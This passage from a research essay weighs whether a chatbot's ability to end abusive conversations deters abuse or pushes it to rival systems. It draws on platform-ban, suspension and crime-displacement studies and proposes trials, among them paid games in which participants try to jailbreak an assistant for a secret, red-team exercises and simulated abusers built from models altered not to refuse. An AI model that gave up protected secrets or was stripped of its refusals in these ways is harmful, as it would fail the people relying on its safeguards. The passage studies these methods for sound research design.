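| r/fatpeoplehate members (22,211) | 21% | 12% |
| Their matched users | 10% | 11% |
| Racist forum's members (3,347) | 19% | 21% |
| Their matched users | 16% | 13% |

The researchers also counted words typical of the two forums' hate speech. Before the closures, members used these words more than the matched users did. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum.

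Much of that drop may have occurred only because members could no longer post in the two forums. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the count included posts made there.

The evidence from other subreddits is more useful. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,201 where former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled their posting, and 275 where former members of the racist forum did. Neither the newcomers nor the existing users there significantly increased their use of hate words. Some members tried to start again in copies such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed these or they died out within weeks.

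In June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 more forums. *The Great Ban* followed 16,828 regular members of 15 popular ones, using their comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the closures. About 15.6% of these members stopped commenting on the site. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, according to software that rates how offensive a comment is. In 14 of the 15 forums, the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed, so Reddit became more civil partly because they left.

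That study had no comparison group. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) added one, made up of 16,955 regular users of three large forums that stayed open. Only about 2% of them left, so the closures probably did drive people away. But toxicity fell by 4.1%, less than it had seemed to. Both studies also found that 5% of users became over 70% more toxic. Some people's language would have worsened over those months anyway, but a minority may well have reacted with resentment. The users who became more toxic mostly didn't post more, and other users gave them little encouragement.

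Di Lizia and Shevchenko studied a far larger group, 189,000 people who had commented at least once in early 2020 in any of 112 forums that were later closed. Unlike Cima and colleagues, they found no extra departures. This may be because they included people who had commented only once, who had less reason to leave than people who were active every month.

After the closures, these people used about 20% fewer slurs per comment in other forums. Their slur use also fell relative to other people in the same discussions, so the improvement didn't come only from moving to politer forums or from stricter moderators. The most active members of the closed forums wrote 5 or 10% more comments elsewhere (the paper gives both figures). Counting slurs from a list misses insults that use other words, but this is probably the best evidence of reform in any of the Reddit studies.

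The fall in slurs took about ten weeks to level off. Di Lizia and Shevchenko suggest that people had been using the language of hostile forums elsewhere on Reddit and gradually lost the habit. If abuse of chatbots is also partly a habit, an exit that interrupted it might do some good over time, but closing a thread interrupts very little if the user starts another within seconds.

### Following people to another site

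Chandrasekharan and colleagues also found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames on Voat, a Reddit rival with looser rules, where similar groups ridiculing fat people had formed. They concluded that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem". The count excludes users who chose a new username there.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two whole communities, r/The_Donald (for supporters of Donald Trump) and r/Incels (for men who blamed their looks for their lack of a partner). Both set up their own websites when Reddit restricted or closed them. The study compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after.

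After the communities moved off Reddit, daily posts fell by 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels, and both attracted far fewer newcomers. Average posts per member rose because the most active members were the ones who moved, rather than because the restrictions provoked people to post more. The researchers found 8,651 people who used the same name before and after The_Donald's move, and 286 for Incels. These people had posted unusually often on Reddit, and typically posted less on the new sites, by about 43% and 31% respectively.

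Hostility did rise in one community, The_Donald. Among posts that mentioned the group's favourite targets, such as "leftists", the share that software rated as toxic jumped by 42% at the time of the move, then declined slowly. People who had kept their usernames also became more toxic, so the departure of milder members can't explain the whole increase. The Incels community showed no significant change in toxicity.

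The number of toxic posts can fall even as their share rises. The_Donald had 55% fewer posts after the move, so if the 42% increase had applied to all the community's posts, 100 toxic posts before the move would have become about 64 after it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues leave open whether a smaller but angrier community does less harm.

Migration sometimes reduces misconduct and sometimes intensifies it. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that matched people banned from Twitter with accounts of the same name on Gab, a site with looser rules. These people became more active and more toxic on Gab after the bans. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that researchers have not reached a consensus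 on whether removing people works.

### Removing people with large audiences

The same 2024 study of influencers measured their audiences, which avoids the problem of tracing the influencers themselves. It covers 165 removals of 101 well-known people, such as the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, from social platforms. The researchers counted Google searches for each person and visits to their Wikipedia page, which should capture public interest wherever the person went next. They compared people whom platforms had already removed with people who would be removed later. After 12 months, removal had reduced searches by an estimated 63% and page views by an estimated 43%. Temporary removals also reduced attention.

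These figures show that a banned person loses something that is hard to replace. They don't show that anyone behaved better, because an influencer could have posted the same things to fewer people on a smaller site.

In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, 2024) is a study of more than 500,000 users. Misinformation fell among both the removed accounts and the people who had followed them. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the drop the removals had caused, because the attack also changed what people were posting. Many people who had spread misinformation but weren't removed also left Twitter, some perhaps in protest or to follow their friends.

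Another study of the same removals shows that truncation can look like success. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a sharp fall in posts from a right-wing community that had included the president's account, but describes the fall as only an apparent success, seen in isolation.

### How criminologists measure displacement

Police have long worried that if they protect one street, burglars will move to the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, introduced a way to estimate how much crime moves, the *weighted displacement quotient*. It needs counts from three places. *A* is the place that gets the extra protection, *B* is where offenders would probably go instead, and *C* is a control area that the measure shouldn't affect.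 With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it, the quotient is

(*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀).

The numerator is the change in the likely destination, and the denominator is the change in the protected place. Dividing each count by the control's count removes changes that happened everywhere, such as a general fall in burglary.

Suppose burglaries in *A* fall from 100 to 60, those in *B* rise from 50 to 70, and those in *C* stay at 100. The numerator is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and the denominator is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the quotient is −0.5. *A* has 40 fewer burglaries and neighbouring *B* has 20 more, so half of the fall has reappeared in *B*.

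If crime in *A* has fallen relative to the control, a quotient of zero means that no crime moved to *B*, and −1 means that all the crime prevented in *A* moved there. Below −1, crime rose more in *B* than it fell in *A*. A positive quotient means that crime also fell in *B*, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefit*. This can happen if, for instance, burglars don't know exactly where the extra protection ends.

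The choice of control can change the answer completely. If burglaries in *C* had fallen from 100 to 80, the denominator would be 0.75 − 1.0 = −0.25 and the numerator 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375, giving a quotient of −1.5. Without the extra protection, burglaries would have been expected to fall to 80 in *A* and 40 in *B*, so the protection prevented 20 burglaries in *A* and added 30 in *B*.

The quotient is also unreliable when the measure does little. If *A* fell only from 100 to 99 while *B* rose from 50 to 55, the quotient would be −5, even though such small changes could easily be chance. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, says that confidence intervals can't be calculated for the quotient, and offers a related statistic that allows them. The quotient also doesn't show the size of the benefit. According to a guide from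 the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the quotient can use counts or rates, but estimating how many crimes a project prevented requires counts.

To apply the quotient to an exit option, *A* could be abusive conversations with the model that has the exit, *B* those with a rival, and *C* those with a third chatbot. The rival would have to share its figures, and the third chatbot would have to be one that displaced users don't move to, which is hard to guarantee. The quotient would tend to understate displacement because it would miss abuse of open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

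### How often crime moves

Crime prevention displaces crime less often than people tend to assume. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder to commit, for example with better locks or lighting. Of the 574 observations that could show whether crime had moved, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed diffusion of benefit.

The 26% is the share of observations in which any displacement appeared, not the share of crime that moved. Research on extra policing in small areas also suggests that crime rarely moves in full. In Camden, for instance, police put more officers into areas with a lot of burglary, violence and drug crime. Crime fell markedly there, and the quotient indicated that the surrounding area benefited too.

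But many evaluations weren't designed to detect displacement, and most of the others checked only nearby areas. They could have missed an offender who travelled across the city or switched to another kind of crime. Someone who leaves Claude for another chatbot is similarly hard to trace, because there is no equivalent of nearby-area data to show where they went.

The low rates may also depend on how hard it is to move. A burglar who goes elsewhere has to travel, learn an unfamiliar area and risk meeting someone who doesn't recognise them, whereas a chatbot user only has to open another website.

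### What a chatbot user doesn't lose

People who insult others on a social platform need their victims to be there. A ban separates them from those victims, who may not follow them to a new site, and from the audience that approves of the insults. The_Donald and Incels lost most of their activity when they moved to smaller sites, even though their leaders had organised the moves. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to losing Reddit's ability to put content in front of people.

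Someone who abuses a chatbot in private has no audience to lose and no one to persuade to move with them, and several other companies offer similar chatbots. Di Lizia and Shevchenko's explanation for why people stayed on Reddit, that other platforms are imperfect substitutes, applies poorly to someone who only wants a machine to insult. It applies better to someone who has spent a year talking to one companion chatbot, which no rival could quickly replace.

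Claude's exit is also much weaker than Reddit's ban. Reddit closed the copies that people made of r/fatpeoplehate, but Anthropic lets users open a copy of a closed chat straight away. The subreddit's former members had to post in forums where moderators enforced the rules and other people might object, whereas the user's next chat with Claude has no other people in it.

These differences suggest that the Reddit results overstate how much reform an exit option would produce, and that displacement could be more common among chatbot users than among burglars. The increase in hostility on some new sites may not carry over to chatbots, because people who leave Reddit can become angrier by joining a site full of others with the same grudge. Someone who moves from Claude to another chatbot doesn't join such a group unless they take their screenshots to a forum where people compare ways of tormenting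 chatbots.

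## Experiments that could tell deterrence from displacement

Each possible effect of an exit option would produce a different pattern when researchers compare users who face the option with similar users who don't.

| Effect | First offences | Repeat offences per account | Time to restart | Detected and independently judged abuse | Abuse of other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fall, if users know about the exit | Fall | Varies, as users return for ordinary tasks | Both fall | Unchanged |
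| Change of tactics | Only detected ones fall | Only detected ones fall | Short | Only detected abuse falls | Unchanged |
| Displacement | Fall, if users know about the exit | Fall | Long, or no return | Both fall | Rises |
| Provocation | Rise, if users know about the exit | Rise | Short | Both rise | Unchanged |
| No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged | Short | Both unchanged | Unchanged |

In a provider's own records, deterrence and displacement differ only in how soon people come back. Even that is ambiguous, because a deterred user may stay away for lack of any other use for the chatbot, while a displaced one may come back to use it for work. Only the last column reliably separates the two.

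As of early December 2026, no company appears to have run or announced a randomised trial of an exit option. Recent trials of suspensions and anti-hate messages on other platforms show how such a trial might work and what could go wrong.

### A trial with five groups

A provider could randomly assign accounts to five groups that differ in how the system responds to persistent abuse.

| Group | What happens |
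|---|---|
| Redirection | The model declines and suggests another topic, and the conversation stays open |
| Instant restart | The model ends the thread, and the user can open another at once |
| Lockout | The model ends the thread, and the user can't open another for an hour |
| Rule lockout | The same lockout, but the notice blames an automatic rule and doesn't mention the model |
| Announced lockout | The same as the lockout group, but users learn about it when they log in, before any offence |

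Comparing instant restart with redirection isolates the effect of closing the thread, and comparing the lockout with instant restart isolates the effect of preventing an immediate restart. The rule lockout differs from the ordinary one only in who seems to have made the decision, so if users offend more after the ordinary lockout, the model's apparent choice is probably provoking them. The announced lockout differs from the ordinary one only in that users know about it in advance, so it is the only group in which an exit could deter people before their first offence.

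The announcement may stop some people from ever triggering the lockout. Those who still trigger it will then be more determined than those who trigger it in the unannounced group, so comparing only locked-out users would make the announcement look worse than it is. The comparison has to include every account in both groups, including those that never triggered the lockout.

The model should also behave the same way in each group until the exit. Mehta found slightly more appeasing replies when Claude had an exit tool, so withholding the tool from one group would change the model's replies as well as remove the exit. The provider could instead give the model the tool in every group and have the software replace the exit with a redirection in the redirection group. Claude's usual warning would then warn users in that group of an exit that never happens. The trial could drop the warning, or add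 a sixth group that gets a warning but no exit.

### Counting people over weeks

The re-offence ratio is zero once a conversation has closed, so a trial of exits has to count abuse over several weeks by account or, preferably, by person.

The closest existing trials are two experiments on the games platform Roblox, reported in *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025). In one, 511,304 users who had broken a rule for the first time in a month were suspended for an hour or a day. In the other, 262,745 users who had broken a second rule within a month were suspended for one day or three. Roblox linked accounts that seemed to belong to the same person and treated them alike. The researchers also started measuring outcomes when the suspension began, because a suspended person could carry on from another account.

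Over the rest of the 26-day experiment, 27.0% of users re-offended after a one-hour suspension and 25.2% after a one-day suspension, a relative fall of 6.7%. In the second experiment, lengthening the suspension from one day to three reduced re-offending from 47.2% to 43.4%. While only the longer suspension was still in force, it lowered re-offending by 33% in the first experiment and 26% in the second. Many users had probably switched accounts, because a suspension that nobody could get round would have lowered re-offending by 100% during that period.

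In Gleason and colleagues' first experiment, the longer suspension seems to have prevented or delayed offences early on, perhaps mainly by keeping people out for a day. There is no sign that people behaved better in the second and third weeks. The gap between the groups was 1.9 percentage points after 7 days, 1.8 after 14 and 1.2 after 21, though the later figures cover fewer people because some joined too late for a full three weeks. Gleason and colleagues conclude that the longer suspensions were still having an effect three weeks later, but their figures are running totals, so the gap at 21 days includes offences from the first week.

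A trial of lockouts should therefore report abuse in weeks two to four separately. It should include everyone who triggered a lockout, even those who offended again in the first week, because excluding them would make the groups no longer comparable.

Counting abusive users is also more reliable than counting abusive messages, because a few users can send much of the abuse. In the first Roblox experiment, users with the shorter suspension received an average of 4.6 reports from other players, but the standard deviation was 98. If a couple of extremely abusive users landed in one group by chance, they could outweigh any effect of the exit option on everyone else.

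### Judging abuse independently

The detector that triggers an exit shouldn't also be used to measure whether the exit worked. Suppose 100 accounts are abusive and the detector catches 80 of them. After the provider introduces an exit, ten users stop and many of the others become subtler, so the detector catches only 45 of the remaining 90. Detected abuse has fallen by 44%, even though only 10% of the abusive users have stopped.

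In the Alexa experiment, Li and colleagues used two detectors. The one that triggered the bot's replies found 64.4% of the offensive remarks in a test sample, and 91.7% of the remarks it flagged were offensive. The one that counted later offences found all of them, but only 82.6% of the remarks it flagged were offensive. Separating the two tasks was sensible, but both detectors looked for known offensive phrases, so neither would have caught a user who switched to politely worded cruelty.

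In a trial of exits, people or a separate model could judge samples of conversations without knowing which group each came from. The samples have to include conversations that the detector did not flag, since any missed abuse will be there. They should also draw more heavily on accounts with earlier offences, or the judges will spend nearly all their time reading harmless chats. Researchers can correct for this uneven sampling when they calculate the totals.

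The judges should see the same amount of text from each conversation, such as the user's first five messages. Otherwise, conversations that the model ended early would look less abusive only because they are shorter.

Small labeling errors matter when abuse is rare. If 1% of accounts are abusive and the judges mislabel 0.5% of the others as abusive, a third of the accounts they call abusive are innocent. A real 20% fall in the number of abusive accounts would then look like a 13% fall.

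### How many accounts a trial needs

Suppose that 1% of accounts are abusive and the provider wants to detect a fall of one fifth, to 0.8%. With *p* as the share of abusive accounts and Δ as the difference to detect, the number of accounts needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / Δ².

This gives 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or about 40,000 accounts per group and 200,000 for all five. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Using a stricter level to account for four comparisons would raise the requirement to about 55,000 accounts per group.

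A large provider has enough users for this trial, but the real effect may be much smaller than a one-fifth reduction. Re-offending fell by a relative 6.7% after Roblox's one-day suspension. If an exit reduced the share of abusive accounts by the same proportion, the trial would need about 350,000 accounts per group, and about four times as many if the effect were half that size.

Measuring repeat offences takes a larger sample, because a group of 40,000 accounts contains only about 400 abusive ones. If 27% of these would re-offend, as on Roblox, detecting a one-fifth drop in that rate takes about 1,080 abusive accounts per group, or about 108,000 accounts of all kinds. The provider can avoid enrolling so many by waiting until an account triggers the exit and assigning it to a group then. Only the announced lockout requires large numbers of ordinary accounts.

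Adjusting for each person's earlier behaviour can make the estimates more precise. Gleason and colleagues adjusted for behaviour in the week before the trial, which removed 83% of the random variation in the number of penalties per user in their first experiment. This helps less with people who have never offended, because their records are all the same.

The results for persistent abusers need to be reported separately, which requires an even larger sample. In the first Roblox experiment, the longer suspension reduced re-offending by 12.6% among people with no earlier violations, but by only 4.4% among those with five or more. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a trial with 73,136 X users in Nigeria, some of whom saw videos of Nigerian celebrities promoting better relations between ethnic groups.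 Hateful posts fell by 2.5% overall, but the effect wasn't significant among the more hateful half of users. An average fall in abuse of Claude could likewise come mostly from people who were only occasionally rude.

With so many groups and measures, a provider could easily pick out a flattering result, so it should publish its choice of main comparisons before anyone analyses the data, as Jahani and colleagues did.

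### When the groups affect each other

These calculations assume that the treatment of one account doesn't affect the behaviour of another. *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (2025) explains that many statistical methods depend on this assumption, known as *no interference*. It can fail when a chatbot user posts a screenshot of an exit and someone in another group sees it.

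Ignoring such spillovers can make a harmful measure look beneficial, a result that *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) attributes to Sobel (2006). Suppose that 1% of accounts would be abusive without any exit. The exit provokes some of the users who have it, and the share of abusive accounts in their group rises to 1.1%. Their screenshots encourage people in the redirection group to try to make the model leave. It never does, so they keep trying, and the abusive share in that group reaches 1.3%. The trial would seem to show that the exit reduced abuse, although it increased abuse in both groups.

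One remedy is to assign whole communities to the same group, so that people mostly talk to others with the same treatment. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, using clusters designed to contain spillover from social sharing. Jahani and colleagues sorted their participants into 4,253 clusters of people who often mentioned each other, and assigned each cluster to receive the videos or not. They then reversed each person's assignment with a probability of 18%, so that some untreated people had many treated contacts and others had few. They found no difference between these two sets, but participants rarely interacted enough to influence one another.

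A chatbot provider generally can't see which of its users know each other, so it might have to assign whole countries, languages or workplaces to each group. Assigning clusters requires more accounts, because people in the same cluster tend to behave alike. The number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between its members. With clusters of 1,000 accounts, even a correlation of 0.001 raises the number needed per group from 40,000 to about 80,000. Clusters would help most in testing the announced lockout, because users can easily pass on an announcement.

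Alternatively, the provider could turn the exit on and off for everyone in randomly chosen weeks, a design called a *switchback*. All users would then be under the same condition at any given time, but someone who faced a lockout in one week might still behave better in the next, when the exit was off. In simulations, *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) found that strong carryover of this kind could reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Carryover is a serious problem for a study of deterrence because the longer an exit deterred people, the smaller the difference between the weeks would be.

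### Following people to other systems

Activity on the original system is only weak evidence about displacement. On Roblox, the one-day suspension had no significant effect on the number of days users were active, and the three-day suspension reduced it by 1.7%, which suggests that few people left altogether. But a person can stay active on one service and misbehave on another, and many chatbot users already use more than one.

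In a study that Binghamton University describes, researchers matched accounts to follow banned users from one social platform to another. Chatbot conversations are private, so researchers would need users' permission to follow them between chatbots. Volunteers could install a browser extension that records their chats with several companies' models, or export their chat histories every month. If the provider assigned these volunteers to the trial's five groups, researchers could compare each group's total abuse across all systems.

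People who enjoy abusing chatbots may not volunteer for these experiments. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users whose toxic comments moderators had removed to talk to a chatbot about their conduct. About 20% agreed when the invitation mentioned the removed comment, and 9% when it was more general. Those with the most toxic histories were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. A request to read private chats would probably put off even more people.

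The same experiment shows why a panel should record behaviour rather than rely on what people say. Many of the 893 participants reflected on their conduct, and some promised to change. But in the four weeks after their comments were removed, people assigned to talk to the chatbot were no less toxic than those who had agreed to take part but never received a conversation. A panel should also ask for consent before assigning people to groups, as Foote and colleagues did, because this keeps the groups comparable.

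A general panel would also contain few abusive users. If 1% of its members were abusive, a panel of 10,000 would have only 20 abusive users in each of the five groups, so the provider would have to invite people with a record of abuse. The panel would still miss chats on other devices and with models that people run at home, and some members would behave better because they knew someone was watching. A rise in abuse elsewhere would be good evidence of displacement, but finding no rise wouldn't rule it out.

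### A paid laboratory game

Researchers can keep track of participants who switch to a rival model by including that model in the experiment. Participants could do ordinary tasks with an assistant that also protects a harmless secret, such as a made-up password. They would earn a little for each task and a bonus for extracting the secret, even though the assistant's rules forbid doing so.

The assistant would have no exit, an exit after which participants could restart immediately, or an exit after which they would have to wait three unpaid minutes. Half of the participants in each condition could also switch to a second assistant whose secret was worth slightly less, making six groups in total.

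The relevant measure is the total number of attempts on both assistants. Suppose participants with a rival available make 100 attempts on the main assistant and 20 on the rival when there is no exit, and 40 and 65 when there is an exit with a wait. Attempts on the main assistant fall by 60, but attempts on the rival rise by 45, so three quarters of the apparent benefit is displacement. If attempts also fall among participants with no rival available, the wait can deter people who have nowhere else to go.

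*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), the study of farewells in companion apps, is a useful precedent. The researchers aimed to recruit 200 people for each of six conditions and paid them $3 for a 15-minute chatbot session. Participants could then keep chatting for up to ten minutes after saying goodbye. A similar unpaid period at the end of the game could show whether people the assistant had shut out would come back when returning no longer earned them anything.

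With 200 people per group, the experiment would compare 400 participants with one kind of exit to 400 with the other. If about half of them tried to extract the secret, it could detect a difference of ten percentage points between the two kinds. Showing reliably that a rival changes the effect of waiting would require a larger difference or many more people.

The game represents jailbreakers better than abusive users. Paying people to insult a chatbot would reveal little about those who do it without being paid. Researchers could instead give participants an assistant that makes irritating mistakes and record who becomes abusive without being asked to, but this would represent frustrated users better than cruel ones.

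### Expert jailbreakers and simulated users

Paid participants are mostly beginners, so researchers could recruit experienced jailbreakers for a separate *red-team exercise*, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers would randomly assign these testers to versions of the model with different exits. They would record only how long each tester spent, whether the attack succeeded and when the tester gave up. Software could check each success automatically and delete the text, so the exercise wouldn't produce a collection of working jailbreaks.

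Testers should be free to stop and earn the same hourly pay on another task. If they had to continue for a fixed time, nobody could tell whether an exit by the AI made them give up.

The analysis has to include the testers who gave up. Suppose that, without an exit, five skilled testers each succeed after one hour and five others after nine, an average of five hours. With an exit, the skilled testers each need two hours and the others give up after four. The average time among successful testers falls from five hours to two, although the exit made the task harder for everyone. Total time divided by the number of successes is a better measure, and it rises from five hours to six.

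Researchers can also simulate abusive users. Ensign and colleagues suggest using a second model for this, either playing a role or altered so that it doesn't refuse. This takes few resources and can show when a model leaves, how often it leaves by mistake and whether someone can avoid the exit by softening their wording.

But a simulated abuser can't show deterrence if it has nothing to lose. Mehta's scripts sent the next message whatever Claude did, and a model instructed to be abusive will probably do much the same in a new chat. Researchers could give the simulated user something to lose, such as a task that an exit would interrupt. The result would then depend on how much they told it to value the task and the abuse, so the experiment could show whether an exit deters a user with those preferences, but not whether real users have them.

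### Comparisons before and after a change

Product changes can also provide evidence when a provider won't run a randomised trial. Anthropic's rule against cruelty, for example, took effect five weeks after the company announced it. If abuse fell during those weeks, the publicity would be a more likely cause than enforcement.

But other things changed at the same time. According to Goa, the same update tightened Anthropic's rules on weapons software, surveillance and AI-controlled hardware. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reports that the update also tightened the election policy ahead of the American midterms. The midterms may also have changed what people discussed with Claude. And Claude could already end conversations before the rule took effect, so the rule may have changed little about what abusive users experienced.

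Researchers can remove some of these influences by comparing products that a change affects with ones it doesn't. In *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, McRae (2025) studied a 2022 change to Google's app store policy that required stricter removal of violent threats and misinformation. The study used more than 28 million posts by 62,000 users of three similar social platforms with different exposure to the policy. Threatening content fell sharply and persistently on the exposed platforms, especially among high-risk users.

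A study could compare a chatbot that gains an exit with another product that runs on the same model and has none, but displacement can badly distort this comparison. Suppose each product has 100 abusive users and the exit moves 20 from the first to the second, leaving 80 and 120. The gap of 40 would make the exit appear to have prevented a great deal of abuse, although there are still 200 abusive users in total. The comparison product should therefore be one that displaced users are unlikely to choose.

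### Privacy, unchecked abuse and harm to the model

These studies require reading or classifying private conversations, which may mention health problems or include details about other people. A provider could have software count offences and show human judges only small samples with names removed. Linking a person's accounts makes the results more accurate but creates a more sensitive record, so the provider should delete the links when the trial ends.

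Consent is difficult because asking people to join a trial of exits tells them that exits exist, and the unannounced groups are not supposed to know. Roblox relied on its terms of service, which allow product experiments, and analysed the data without names. It also excluded users under 13 and the most serious violations. A chatbot provider could tell all users that it tests responses to abuse, let them opt out and publish the details afterwards.

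People in the lockout groups could lose access by mistake or when they badly need help. A trial should exclude conversations about self-harm or immediate danger, keep lockouts short and let users appeal. In the redirection group, the risk is instead that users continue conduct that an exit might have stopped. The provider should keep refusing harmful requests and banning accounts for serious violations in every group, and stop the trial early if one group does clearly worse.

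A company without an exit option can avoid much of this difficulty by introducing one gradually. If it randomly chooses which accounts get the option first, the others serve as a comparison group for a few months, and nobody loses an existing protection.

Researchers also have to consider the model's interests, if it might have any. Ensign and colleagues warn that telling a model about an exit could make it expect a distressing conversation and trust the user less. They also warn that a model used to having an exit might report distress when it doesn't have one. The fairest comparison between groups may be the worst for the model, because in the redirection group the software would keep the model in conversations it tried to leave. The provider could limit this by letting the exit work after ten more abusive messages. Four hundred abusive accounts would then send at most 4,000 more abusive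 messages in the conversations where they first triggered the exit.

Laboratory studies that invite people to be cruel would create abuse that wouldn't otherwise happen, which is another reason to have participants extract a harmless secret instead. Not running a trial also carries a risk for the model, because if exits provoke abuse, a provider that never tests them could keep exposing the model to more of it.
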